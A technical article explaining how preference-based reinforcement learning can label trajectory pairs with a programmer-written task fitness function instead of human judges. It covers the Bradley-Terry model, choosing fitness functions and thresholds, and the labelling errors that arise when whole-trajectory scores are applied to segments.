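# Labelling trajectories with a task fitness function instead of human comparisons

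## Preference learning and the idea of replacing the human judge

Preference learning is a family of methods for training an AI system on judgements about which of two behaviours is better. Usually people make these judgements by watching two short clips of a robot, or reading two answers from a chatbot, and picking the one they like more. Self-labelling keeps the training procedure but replaces the people with a function, written by a programmer, that scores each finished attempt at a task. Attempts that reach a chosen threshold count as preferred, and the rest count as dispreferred. The approach comes from robot control, but it also fits language-model agents, which often work on tasks where a program can check the result.

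### From two clips to a reward

Both versions rest on reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error. At each step the system observes a state (the positions and speeds of a robot's joints, say, or the text so far in a language model's task) and takes an action, such as a motor command or the next line of code. The policy is the rule or model that chooses the actions. A trajectory is the full record of states and actions in one attempt at a task, and a segment is a short stretch of a trajectory. The system also receives a number at each step, the reward, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward.

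Someone has to supply the reward, though in an arcade game the score can serve. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as examples of tasks for which it is unclear how to write a suitable reward. People can still recognise a clean table, and the paper's method needs only that kind of judgement.

Preference learning works as a loop. The policy produces trajectories, and a program picks pairs of one- to two-second segments from them to show a person as video clips. The person picks one, calls them equally good, or declines to compare them. A choice puts all the label's weight on one segment, a tie splits it equally, and the program discards pairs the person could not compare. Two segments with their label make a preference pair. A neural network, the reward model, then learns to give each step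 a reward so that the preferred segment in a pair has the higher total. The policy trains on those rewards, improves, and produces new clips for the person to judge.

Because the reward model replaces the person's judgment most of the time, the person sees less than 1% of what the agent does. Contractors took three to five seconds to compare a typical pair, and each experiment needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. With 700 human labels per task, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward across a set of simulated robots. A simulated hopping robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour.

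### The Bradley–Terry model

Turning choices into numbers requires an assumption about how the two relate. Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. Write R(A) for the total reward of segment A, summed over its steps, and R(B) for the total of segment B. The chance that the judge prefers A is then

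P(A over B) = exp(R(A)) / [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B)))]

If A totals 5.386 and B totals 4, the gap is 1.386. The exponential of 1.386 is 4, so the odds of preferring A are four to one, or 80%. Totals of 1.386 and 0 would give the same answer, since only the gap matters. A gap of zero gives 50%, and a gap of 4 gives about 98%. Elo ratings in chess work in much the same way, since the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

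Training picks the rewards that make the recorded labels as likely as possible. The penalty for each pair is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the judge's actual choice. When the model gives A an 80% probability, the penalty is 0.22 if the judge picked A and 1.61 if the judge picked B, so surprising labels change the rewards much more than expected ones. Wrong labels are often surprising, so errors often have a large effect. Christiano and colleagues reduced this effect by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time. Under that assumption the 80% becomes 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 77%, and the prediction cannot exceed 95%, however large the gap in reward.

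A label applies to a whole segment and does not identify which step made the difference. The reward model has to learn this from many pairs in which good and bad steps appear in different combinations. The formula takes only pairs and labels, so the labels can come from any source, not just a person.

### The fitness function

The score that takes the judge's place has its own history. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, started from evolution. An animal's fitness is its success in reproducing, but the animal learns from other signals, which evolution built in because they tended to serve that end. The paper separates the two formally. Take a learning agent, a range of environments, a set of candidate reward functions, and a fitness function F that maps the agent's whole history to a single number. Let the agent learn under each candidate reward and score the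 resulting history with F. The optimal reward is the candidate with the highest expected fitness:

r* = the r that maximises E[F(h)], where h is the agent's history when it learns from r

Later work calls this search the reward design problem. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang et al., 2023), which uses a language model to write candidate rewards as code, defines the problem in terms of an environment, a space of reward functions, a learning algorithm that turns a reward into a policy, and a fitness function F that scores the policy.

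The 2009 experiments show that a reward that differs from F can raise F more than F itself does. In a small grid world, food sits in one corner and water in another. The agent gains one point of fitness for every step on which it is not hungry, and drinking adds none. But a thirsty agent cannot eat, and thirst returns at random. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. The best one gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty and −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty, so it included a small penalty for thirst, which F does not. Every reward function that beat the best one based only on hunger also penalised thirst. The size of the penalty mattered too, because rewards that made relief from thirst too attractive kept the agent drinking when it should have been eating.

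A function that judges the outcome is usually easier to write than one that guides the learner. For a robot at a door, F can be a test of whether the door ended up open. A step-by-step reward has to put a value on reaching towards the handle, gripping it, turning it and pulling, and balance those values so that no detour earns more reward. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) had 30 reinforcement learning experts write reward functions for a version of the same hungry-thirsty world. The performance metric was just the number of steps without hunger. Even so, 53% of the experts wrote reward functions that failed to encode the task, meaning that the best policy under the reward differed significantly from what the expert wanted. They tended to rate how good each state and action looked by itself, while the algorithm adds rewards up over time. For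 instance, if the reward for being hungry but not thirsty is at least as high as the reward for having eaten, the best plan is to walk to the water and keep drinking.

F is hard to learn from. A robot that never opens the door scores zero on every attempt, even if some attempts came closer than others. Ma and colleagues make the same complaint, that a fitness score measures how well a policy did overall but gives no information about why. Preference learning can help with this. *Integrating task objectives for improved performance of preference-based reinforcement learning* (Hu, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) replaces the hand-written reward in the reward design problem with a reward model. Its self-teacher-learning method combines fitness-based labels with expert comparisons. F ranks the trajectories, the ranking supplies the preference pairs, and the reward model uses these trajectory-level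 judgements to assign rewards to individual steps.

"Fitness" has another meaning in this literature. In *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (Bewley and Lecue, 2022), F is latent. It is the true quality of a behaviour in the eyes of a human observer, who cannot write F down or score a single trajectory and can only say which of two is better. Under self-labelling, F is a piece of code. The intended objective is what the people who set the task want, including anything the code does not measure, and a hand-written F is already a proxy for it before training begins.

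### Why avoid asking people

The obvious reason to replace the human judge is money. Christiano and colleagues (2017) estimated that 5,000 labels for an Atari game cost about $36 in labour at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing. Human labels for language models cost much more. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) estimate $1.30 for one human-labelled example and one to two cents for an example that language models both generate and judge. At every budget where they tried both, the synthetic data did as well or better. However, adding more of it stopped helping after a few hundred dollars, while results from one of the human datasets kept improving with scale, so the price of a label is a poor guide to its value. In simulation, a fitness function costs almost nothing per label once somebody has written it, but on a physical robot somebody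 may first have to find a way to detect success, such as whether a door is open.

People also contradict themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs of chatbot responses twice, three days apart, and preferred the same side in 68% of 75 comparisons. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, secretly swapped some of the answers that 50 annotators had chosen and asked them to justify the swapped answers as their own choices. The annotators failed to notice 91% of 200 swaps, though missing a swap is not the same as having had no preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that leaving out the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. They also acknowledge that people probably hold stable preferences where one response is clearly better.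 All three results concern text, some of it on contested matters of value, so the problem is probably smaller for a judge deciding whether a robot walked or fell over.

Tiredness also makes human labels less reliable. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) tracked three annotators who were labelling the sentiment of texts rather than comparing pairs. Their average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4–1.5 in the training batch to 1.7–1.9 in the late batches, and long runs became common in the same batches where agreement fell fastest. Hu and colleagues add that preferences can be intransitive, meaning that a judge may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. No set of reward totals can reproduce such a cycle, so the reward model has to get at least one of the three pairs wrong.

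A deterministic fitness function has none of these faults. It always gives the same trajectory the same score, and preferences based on those scores cannot form a cycle. But its errors are just as consistent. If the code counts a door as open when it is barely ajar, every barely opened door in the data gets the wrong label.

### Human labels, scripted teachers and self-labels

Experiments in this field also use computed labels for a quite different purpose, and readers can easily take one kind for the other.

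A scripted teacher is a program that replaces the human judge in an experiment. It compares two segments by the benchmark's own reward function, which the experimenters hide from the agent. Christiano and colleagues had already run such a "synthetic oracle" alongside their human contractors. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) made the method a standard test in *B-Pref*, arguing that testing algorithms with real people is too slow and that nobody has access to a person's true reward function. Since a perfect judge is unrealistic, they built scripts with human-like faults. One flips 10% of its answers, one chooses at random with Bradley–Terry probabilities, and one gives extra weight to the end of the segment. Others skip pairs in which neither segment is good, or declare a tie when the total rewards are close.

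Labelling comparisons with a task fitness function instead of human judgement is still common. The main experiments in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) use only labels from a script that makes no errors. Good results with these labels show that an algorithm can recover a known reward from comparisons, but not that the reward matches what people want, because the same function is used to produce the labels and evaluate the result. People's preferences do differ from such functions. In comparisons described in *Residual Reward Models* (2025), most labellers preferred the segment with the lower benchmark return, because a high-scoring movement can look clumsy to someone watching.

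A self-label also comes from a program, but it is the real training signal rather than an imitation of a person, for use when no hidden reward exists to check the outcome against. If F leaves something out, further training on self-labels alone will not restore it. Hu and colleagues use both kinds of label in their experiments, with a scripted teacher playing the expert and F supplying the self-labels, so "feedback" in their results means what the scripted teacher provides. Labels from a language-model judge, like the cheap ones that Banerjee and colleagues priced, fit neither category, since the judge is a trained model and its standard is not written out as a formula.

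### What changes when F replaces the judge

Preference learning became attractive because nobody could write the reward for some tasks, so it is odd that self-labelling brings back a written score. The defence is that F only has to score a finished attempt, which is much easier than guiding every step. Whether that is enough depends on the task. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes that in language model training, preference training mostly handles style and preferences that are hard to quantify, while reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards handles work that a program can check. Self-labelling uses preference training even though a program can compute its score.

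When F replaces the human judge, the method still uses pairs, the Bradley–Terry formula and a reward model, and the labels become consistent and take little effort to produce. But they may be less useful for training than human judgements. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues asked human judges to prefer clips in which a simulated four-legged robot called Ant was standing upright. Training on those judgements clearly beat training on labels scripted from the benchmark's reward, even though that reward already included a hand-written bonus for staying upright. The experiment had only one run with human labels.

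## Writing the fitness function and setting the threshold

With self-labelling, people use their judgement when they write the code instead of when they compare trajectories. They have to decide what F measures, how to turn the measurements into a score, and what score is good enough.

For example, a robot arm has to open a door, and F is the door's final angle in degrees. The arm makes six attempts. In one of them, T2, it slams the door, so a person who watches all six ranks T2 fourth, even though it has the second-largest angle.

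| Trajectory | Final angle (F) | Person's rank |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | 85° | 1 |
| T2 (slams the door) | 70° | 4 |
| T3 | 62° | 2 |
| T4 | 58° | 3 |
| T5 | 20° | 5 |
| T6 | 0° | 6 |

Six trajectories make 15 pairs. F and the person agree on 13 of them and disagree on T2 against T3 and T2 against T4.

### Scoring the outcome or the path

An outcome score, such as the door angle, depends only on how the attempt ended. Hu and colleagues use six tasks from Meta-World, a collection of simulated jobs for a robot arm that includes opening a door, pressing a button and sweeping a ball into a hole. Each task has a success indicator, a yes-or-no test of whether the arm did the job. The person who writes the test does not need to know how to do the task, and the arm can find its own method. But the arm also loses no points for a bad method, such as slamming the door.

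Some tasks have no end state to test. Hu and colleagues also use DMControl, a set of simulated bodies that learn to move. Its walker should walk at 1 m/s, its "cheetah" should run at 10 m/s, and its four-legged robot should walk at 5 m/s. A cheetah that reaches 10 m/s only on the last step has not done the task, so F has to cover the whole path. In the paper's general formula, F adds up a score for every step:

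F(τ) = Σ f(s_t, a_t)

Here τ is the trajectory, and f scores the state s and action a at step t.

Summing a success test over steps also changes what it rewards. Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, score a drawer-opening robot by the share of steps on which the drawer is open by at least 0.35. In a 500-step attempt, a robot that opens the drawer after 100 steps and keeps it open scores 0.8, while one that takes 400 steps scores 0.2. Both open the drawer, but this F also rewards speed, even if speed isn't a goal.

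For a physical robot, the four-legged Unitree Go1, Hu and colleagues wrote a path score from geometry. The robot had to walk with its body 0.2 m above the ground, level in one test and tilted by 30° in another. The height of each corner j of the body is

h_j = h_base + x_j sin θ + y_j sin φ

where h_base is the height of the body, x_j and y_j give the corner's position on it, and θ and φ are the pitch and roll angles. The error E is the average distance between the four corners and their target heights h_j*:

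E = ¼ Σ |h_j − h_j*|, and f = −E

If the body is level but 3 cm too high, every corner is off by 3 cm and E is 0.03 m. E is also 0.03 m if the height is right but the front corners are 3 cm too high and the rear ones 3 cm too low. An average height would miss this tilt because the high and low corners would cancel out. E reflects the tilt but gives both faults the same score, so neither is preferred. E also doesn't measure how the legs move, which Hu and colleagues handled with separate terms in the robot's reward for smooth, physically plausible motion.

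F can only use measurable quantities. Cardenoso and Caarls point out that in a released version of Eureka, which uses a language model to write rewards, the fitness function for two running robots depends on an internal simulator variable that is not in the robots' observations. This works in simulation, but a real robot would need another sensor or an estimate of the variable.

### Binary or graded scores

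A success indicator returns 1 or 0, so it already contains a threshold. The drawer test, for example, counts a drawer as open at 0.35 but not at 0.34. A graded score, such as the door angle, also ranks trajectories within the failures and within the successes, and lets you choose the threshold later.

For a language model that writes code, F usually comes from a test suite, a set of small programs that run the new code on prepared inputs and check the results. The binary version records only whether every test passes, so an agent that passes 19 tests out of 20 gets the same score as one that passes none. The graded version, the fraction of tests passed, distinguishes these two agents, but it also gives credit for tests that passed before the agent started. If the task is to fix one bug, and 19 of the 20 tests already pass while the remaining one checks for the bug, an agent that changes nothing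 scores 0.95.

Target speeds raise a similar problem. If F is minus the distance from 10 m/s, a cheetah running at 12 m/s scores the same as one running at 8 m/s. If F only penalises speeds below 10 m/s, the cheetah running at 12 m/s gets the maximum score. The right version depends on whether 10 m/s is an exact target or a minimum, and "run at 10 m/s" could mean either.

### Combining several measures

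A programmer who has watched T2 could add a penalty of p degrees to F for the slam, which would lower T2's score to 70 − p. The order then matches the person's ranking for any p between 12 and 50. With a smaller penalty T2 stays above T4, and with a larger one it falls below T5, which barely moved the door. This range is wide, but the programmer needs the person's ranking to find it.

With strict priorities, F doesn't need a weight. If F ranks every attempt without a slam above every attempt with one, and then sorts by angle within each group, the order is T1, T3, T4, T5, T6, T2. This fixes both of the original mistakes but introduces two new ones, because the person prefers T2 to T5 and T6, so agreement is still 13 out of 15.

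Using the slam as a veto works better here. If the door must reach 60° without a slam, T1 and T3 succeed and the other four fail. Pairing each success with each failure gives eight labels, and the person agrees with all of them. T2, T5 and T6 are all failures, so F does not have to rank them.

*PREFINE* (Verma, Kulur and colleagues, 2026) combines a veto with a ranking to make simulated robots safer. Each recorded trajectory has a cost for unsafe behaviour at each step, and it counts as safe if the total cost is below a limit and unsafe otherwise. The preferred set is 100 trajectories from the top reward levels of the safe group, and the dispreferred set is 20 from the bottom 100 of the unsafe group, sorted by cost. The method is intended for settings where people would judge safety, but the experiments use the cost limit to label trajectories. As Verma and colleagues acknowledge, a "safe"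 trajectory can still contain unsafe actions, since the limit applies only to the total.

A cost limit also has to match the length of the trajectory or segment it applies to. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (Gong, Varakantham and Kumar, 2026) labels short segments, so it scales the limit down in proportion. If the limit is 40 for 1,000 steps, the limit for a 50-step segment is 2. If every segment stays within its share, the whole trajectory stays within the limit. But a single collision can push a segment over its share even when the trajectory is well under the limit overall.

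Gong and colleagues keep safety labels separate from preferences about reward, and they tested the effect of merging the two into one label. In the merged version, a segment counts as good only if it is safe and earned more reward than its partner. Average normalised reward across three groups of simulated tasks fell from 0.22–0.28 to 0–0.10. The merged labels did not reliably make the robots safer either, since the average safety cost in one group was 1.70, above the limit of 1. The paper attributes the low rewards to the fact that many of the "good" segments were safe but earned little, and had only just beaten their partners. The merged version also dropped the part of training that learns from preferences, so the labels may not account for the whole difference. Still, giving dangerous segments and safe but low-reward ones the same "bad" label hides a distinction the robot needs to learn.

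### Setting the threshold

When F is only the angle, the threshold determines which pairs get a label and which mistakes end up in the data. The table shows every success paired with every failure.

| Threshold | Successes | Labels that match the person | Orderings left unlabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80° | T1 | 5 of 5 | All ten among T2, T3, T4, T5 and T6 |
| 65° | T1, T2 | 6 of 8 | T1–T2, and all six among T3, T4, T5 and T6 |
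| 60° | T1, T2, T3 | 8 of 9 | T1–T2, T1–T3, T2–T3, T4–T5, T4–T6 and T5–T6 |
| 50° | T1, T2, T3, T4 | 8 of 8 | All six among T1, T2, T3 and T4, and T5–T6 |

With the threshold at 80°, every label is right, but a door that opened to 70° counts as a failure along with one that never moved, and two thirds of the orderings have no label. At 65°, the slam in T2 counts as better than the gentler attempts T3 and T4, and both labels are wrong. Lowering the threshold to 60° makes T3 a success, which removes one of the errors, and lowering it to 50° removes the other.

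Agreement therefore does not rise or fall steadily with the threshold. A label is wrong only when F puts two trajectories in the wrong order and the threshold falls between them. Moving the threshold can hide these ordering errors but cannot correct them, because no threshold on the angle alone will label T3 or T4 as better than T2. At 50° the labels agree perfectly with the person, but none of them discourages slamming in an attempt that opens the door.

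A threshold also discards the size of the difference. At 60°, T3 beats T4 by 4° and T1 beats T6 by 85°, but both pairs get the same label. One remedy is to leave a gap between the thresholds for success and failure. If successes must reach 60° and failures must stay below 30°, T4 is excluded and all six remaining labels match the person's ranking. However, this produces fewer labels, and fewer of them are for pairs with similar scores.

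Hu and colleagues write their success condition as F(τ) ≥ δ, where δ is the threshold. They count only one new parameter, how often their method trains on self-labels, but with a graded F somebody also has to choose δ. They note that trajectories above the threshold range from smooth and efficient to erratic and barely successful, and rely on expert comparisons to distinguish them.

A fixed threshold keeps the definition of success constant throughout training, but it may produce no labels when they are most needed. Suppose the arm's first six attempts open the door by 0°, 0°, 2°, 5°, 9° and 20°. With a threshold of 60°, none of them succeeds, so there are no pairs. Hu and colleagues avoid this problem by starting with expert comparisons alone and storing only dispreferred trajectories until the next phase. Later, the arm may open the door every time, leaving no new failures to pair with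 the successes.

Labelling the top half of each batch as successes always gives both successes and failures. In the first batch, the attempts that reached 5°, 9° and 20° would succeed and those that reached 0°, 0° and 2° would fail, which at least teaches the arm to move the door. But half of every batch must fail, even when all six attempts end between 84° and 90°, and the labels then mostly record differences that don't matter. The rule also needs a graded score, because if F is binary and every attempt fails, the choice of top half is arbitrary.

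One compromise is to let the threshold move, as *REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues, 2024) does when selecting among reward functions written by a language model. *REvolve* keeps a new reward function if its fitness is at least the average of its group, so the average never falls. It uses the average rather than the best score to keep some variety. The same rule could apply to trajectories, but a program that stores successes and failures separately would have to sort them again whenever the threshold moved. For example, T5 (20°) is a success at a threshold of 15°. If it stays in the success store after the threshold rises to 60°, the program may pair it with T4 (58°), now a failure, and label T5 as better, which contradicts F.

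The exact threshold does not always matter much. When Verma and colleagues tried cost limits of 30, 40 and 50, rewards stayed high and costs rose only slightly as the limit increased. They chose their preferred examples from the top of the safe group, so changing the limit probably affected few of those examples.

### How experts get rewards wrong

People tend to make these choices by trial and error. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 reinforcement learning practitioners, and 92% had designed their most recent reward function that way. Their study of 30 experts in the hungry-thirsty world is the best evidence on how trial and error goes wrong, although it concerns rewards rather than fitness functions.

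Each participant had an hour to choose a reward function, a learning algorithm and its settings. The reward function consisted of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Participants received $40, with a $10 bonus if their agent finished in the top ten. They were mostly PhD students, and they tried an average of 4.1 reward functions each. Although any of the available algorithms could have learned from the plain metric, 97% of participants added rewards or penalties to guide the agent.

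Most participants failed to encode the task, mostly in the harder layouts. Of the 30 rewards, 25 led to the right behaviour when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 did when they were in opposite corners. One participant gave 0.5 for being hungry but not thirsty and 1 for being neither. Under this reward, the agent does best by going to eat if the food is nearby, but by staying put and collecting 0.5 at every step if the food is far away. At least 11 participants wrote a reward that worked in the easy layout but not in the hard one, so testing only the easy layout would have missed the problem.

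In their spoken comments, 83% of participants judged states one at a time, while only 30% mentioned that rewards add up.

Trial and error also fitted rewards to particular algorithms. Among the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layout, 15 had discarded a reward that did much better than their submission with at least one standard algorithm. One participant dropped a reward that gave 138,092 steps without hunger over training and submitted one that gave 1,031 with the same algorithm. In a separate computer experiment, Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well agents did with them, then changed how much the agents valued future reward and ranked the functions again. The two rankings were almost unrelated, with correlations between 0.04 and 0.12.

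A fitness function avoids some of this trial and error, since it scores finished attempts and does not have to suit a learning algorithm. But a programmer who adjusts the threshold until training goes well is still using trial and error, and the threshold may not suit another algorithm. The fitness function also needs checking in both easy and hard conditions, such as with a loose door and a stiff one.

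### Is F easier to write than a reward?

Hazra and colleagues object that relying on a fitness function creates a "chicken-and-egg dilemma", because anyone who could write a good measure of success could arguably write a good reward just as easily. They are thinking of tasks such as driving, where people recognise good behaviour but struggle to put it into a formula. Their own method replaces F with human evaluators, who watch pairs of 30- to 40-second clips and pick the better one. An Elo rating turns their choices into fitness scores.

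The usual answer is that judging an outcome is easier than guiding every step towards it. Booth and colleagues provide some support for this, since their metric can be stated in one line, yet most of the experts could not choose four numbers that encoded it. The Eureka experiments provide more support. Ma and colleagues tested the system on 20 tasks for a pair of simulated robot hands, each with a binary success test and a detailed reward written by researchers. Using the success test to choose among its own candidate rewards, Eureka matched or beat the human rewards on 15 of the 20 tasks. If a good reward were as easy to write as a success test, there should have been less room for improvement.

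The objection is stronger when the task is easy to learn. In the hungry-thirsty world, the metric itself was the best of 107 rewards for two of the four algorithms that Booth and colleagues compared, so anyone with a good F there already had a good reward. A separate reward becomes necessary when an agent rarely succeeds by chance, and those are the tasks where it matters most that F is easier to write than a reward.

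The answer fails when how a task is done is part of the goal. A test of whether a car arrived would pass a drive that frightened its passengers. F would also need weighted terms for braking, speed and distance from other cars, and choosing the weights is much the same work as designing a reward. The Go1 score is a weak defence of self-labelling for a related reason. Its f gives the robot a number at every step and could serve directly as a reward, so writing F was no easier than writing a reward. The objection is weaker for another task that Hazra and colleagues use, in which a simulated hand has to open a door within 400 steps, because a program can easily check whether the door is open.

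It also fails when success is hard to detect. Hu and colleagues accept that reliable fitness functions are hard to design for very complex or unstructured tasks. They suggest training a classifier on examples labelled as successes or failures, or using a vision-language model to judge the final scene. Either might work, but F would then be a learned model rather than a formula, and its mistakes would be harder to find by reading the code. The classifier would also need labels from people, though a success label is simpler to give than a comparison.

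### Eureka and the attempt to remove F

Eureka automates the writing of rewards but needs F as an input. In each round, a language model writes 16 candidate rewards, a simulator trains a policy on each, and the model then revises the candidate whose policy scores highest on F. After five rounds and several restarts, the system returns the reward whose policy scored highest overall. Its rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of 29 tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. Because F both guided the search and measured the result, these figures show that Eureka is good at raising F, but not that F was the right measure.

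Ma and colleagues acknowledge that F "may not fully align with human intent". To test training without F, they taught a simulated humanoid to run by having a person describe in words what to correct after each round. They then showed 20 people a video of this humanoid and a video of one trained on Eureka's best original reward. A large majority preferred the humanoid trained with human feedback, which ran a little slower but had a safer and more stable gait.

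Cardenoso and Caarls tried to remove the hand-written F. Their system, LEARN-Opt, starts from a plain-language description of the robot and its task and doesn't need a supplied fitness function. One language model proposes a way to measure performance, and another turns the proposal into code that scores and ranks the candidate rewards. The system does this three times to produce three separate scoring programs, then picks the best candidate by vote.

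Over ten runs on each of five tasks, LEARN-Opt's best reward did better than Eureka's best at opening a drawer, balancing a pole and making a four-legged robot run, but worse at controlling a quadcopter and making a humanoid run. With LEARN-Opt's best reward, the drawer was open on 52% of steps, against 26% with Eureka's best and 36% with the simulator's standard reward, though these averages varied a lot between training runs. For both systems, the average run did worse than the standard reward on every task, so a user would need several runs and some way to pick the best.

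The experiment used hand-written measures to compare the ten finished rewards and pick the best. It also used them to choose the number of judges, by checking how often the judges' vote agreed with the measures. LEARN-Opt therefore still relied on F for evaluation, though it searched without it.

Cardenoso and Caarls also gave LEARN-Opt the hand-written measures to use during the search. The four-legged robot's average speed over ten runs rose from 5.30 to 7.01, close to the 7.04 reached with the standard reward, and the results varied much less. The quadcopter's average distance from its target fell from 0.75 to 0.46. The humanoid and the drawer task improved only slightly, and pole balancing got a little worse.

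## Turning scores into preference pairs

Once F and the threshold exist, a program can produce preference pairs without anyone watching the robot. The simplest version, which Hu and colleagues use alongside expert comparisons, goes as follows:

1. Run the current policy until the attempt ends, and record the trajectory.
2. Compute F for the whole trajectory.
3. If the score reaches the threshold, store the trajectory in a success buffer. Otherwise, store it in a failure buffer.
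4. Pick a trajectory from each buffer and draw a random segment from it.
5. Label the segment from the success buffer as preferred, and fit the reward model to the pair.

The policy then trains on the updated rewards and produces new trajectories. Hu and colleagues fit the reward model to self-labels every 1,000 iterations on the Meta-World tasks and every 5,000 on DMControl. The buffers add less than 20 MB of memory.

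A few trajectories can yield millions of pairs. If each attempt lasts 500 steps and a segment is 50 steps long, one trajectory contains 451 overlapping segments. Pairing every segment from ten successes with every segment from ten failures then gives about 20 million pairs. But all the labels come from 20 scores, so they contain far less information than 20 million separate comparisons would.

### When one buffer is empty

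A policy that succeeds in 1% of attempts needs 100 attempts on average to reach its first success. Without the expert comparisons that Hu and colleagues use at this stage, self-labelling needs another way to start.

One option is to make the early attempts more varied. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) notes that a random policy also produces uninformative comparisons for human judges, and that a common remedy is to let the robot explore before preference training begins. During this stage, the robot's reward is the logarithm of the distance between its current state and the k-th nearest state it has visited, so the reward is higher in unfamiliar states. The robot may open the door by accident, but this reward does not guide it towards the door.

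Once a batch of attempts includes a success, *SRPO* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) ranks the failures by how closely they resemble the successes. A model pretrained on robot videos turns each attempt into a list of numbers, and a failed attempt scores higher the closer its numbers are to those of the nearest group of successes. *SRPO* uses these scores as rewards, but they could also be used to label which of two failures is preferred.

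Fei and colleagues began with a policy trained on one demonstration per task. Its success rate on LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks, rose from 48.9% to 99.2% in 200 training steps. Ranking the failures probably accounts for only part of this gain, because SimpleVLA-RL, which learns only from success or failure, reached 96.9% in the paper's comparison, though it may have started from a different policy. Ranking failures this way requires the pretrained video model and at least one success.

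Late in training, the opposite problem appears, with too few failures to pair with successes. Language-model agents often attempt the same task several times so that a program can compare the attempts. If an agent makes eight attempts per task and succeeds 95% of the time, all eight succeed with probability 0.95⁸, or 66%, so about two thirds of the groups produce no pairs. A buffer of old failures helps, but a weaker policy produced them, so the reward model may already rank them correctly. If it gives the successful segment a 98% chance of being preferred, the penalty is only 0.02 and training on the pair barely changes the model. Recent failures are rarer but more informative, so it makes sense to sample them more often.

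### One score for every segment

F scores a whole trajectory, but the reward model receives segments. The algorithm treats every segment of a successful trajectory as good, even those where the robot fumbled, and every segment of a failed trajectory as bad, even those where it did well.

Suppose a robot arm reaches for a door handle in the same way on every attempt, and this takes up the first 60% of each trajectory. Successful and failed attempts differ only in the last 40%. If the program draws the two segments independently, and we ignore the few that straddle the boundary, there are four kinds of pair:

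| Segment from a success | Segment from a failure | Share of pairs | Meaning of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | Reaching | 36% | None, since the behaviour is the same |
| Opening the door | Reaching | 24% | Opening is better than reaching |
| Reaching | Failing to open it | 24% | Reaching is better than failing |
| Opening the door | Failing to open it | 16% | Opening is better than failing |

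In 36% of pairs (0.6 × 0.6), both trajectories are reaching movements that are just alike, but the label still marks one as better with full certainty. The labels on the other 64% put opening, reaching and failing in the right order, which explains how the simple algorithm can work at all.

Hu and colleagues justify the certain labels by imagining an ideal reward R*, which would train the best possible policy according to F. They assume that any segment from a higher-scoring trajectory earns far more under R* than any segment from a lower-scoring one. The Bradley–Terry probability of preferring the first segment is then close to 1, so they replace it with 1. Their argument that the reward model approaches R* depends on this step. If the two segments are identical, however, they earn the same reward and the correct probability is 50%.

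With enough data, these labels mostly cancel out, because the same reaching movement is equally likely to come from either buffer, but with 20 trajectories they may not. If the successful attempts happened to start with the arm slightly to the left, the reward model can lower its penalty by rewarding that starting position, even though it has nothing to do with opening the door.

Labels can also be misleading on average. Suppose failed attempts often end with the arm stuck at the handle, and segments at the handle make up 50% of the failure buffer but only 10% of the success buffer. Among pairs with exactly one segment at the handle, that segment comes from a success in 5% of all pairs (0.1 × 0.5) and from a failure in 45% (0.9 × 0.5). The handle segment therefore loses in 90% of these pairs, and the reward model may learn to penalise being at the handle, where the arm has to go to open the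 door. It can avoid this only if it learns to distinguish turning the handle from being stuck there.

A scripted teacher doesn't make this error, because it scores each segment separately. Experiments that flip some of a scripted teacher's labels are therefore a poor guide to self-labels. Cheng and colleagues cite earlier evidence that flipping 10% of labels can badly damage performance. But random flips often mislabel pairs that clearly differ, while many of the errors here are on pairs with almost no difference.

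Methods for removing wrong labels may also miss these errors. The filter in *RIME* keeps a pair if its label is not too surprising given the reward model's prediction, drops it if the label is more surprising, and reverses the label in extreme cases. For two identical reaching movements, the model predicts 50%, so the penalty for surprise is 0.69 with either label. That is low enough that the filter will usually keep the pair.

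Drawing segments differently doesn't solve the problem either. Taking both segments from the same point in their trajectories raises the share of meaningless pairs from 36% to 60%. Drawing only from the last 40% of each trajectory removes the meaningless pairs, but it requires knowing where the attempts diverge, and the reward model then learns nothing about reaching. Using whole trajectories makes every label match F, but the reward model then has to infer which of 500 steps mattered.

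### Ties and margins

The program should label two indistinguishable segments as a tie. If the reward model gives one segment an 80% chance of being preferred, the penalty for a tie is 0.92, compared with 0.69 at 50%, so training pulls the two rewards together. The program could instead discard the pair.

The difficulty is finding the ties. Leaving a gap between the success and failure thresholds doesn't help, because an attempt that opens the door to 85° and one that never moves it may begin with the same reaching movement.

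If F is a sum of step scores, the program can score segments the same way. Hu and colleagues did this with the Go1 robot, drawing segments at random and comparing how far the robot's body was from its target position in each. Using only F, a programmer could also declare a tie whenever the average errors differ by less than, say, half a centimetre. But a test of whether the door is open gives zero to every segment before the door opens, so nearly all pairs are ties and few useful labels remain.

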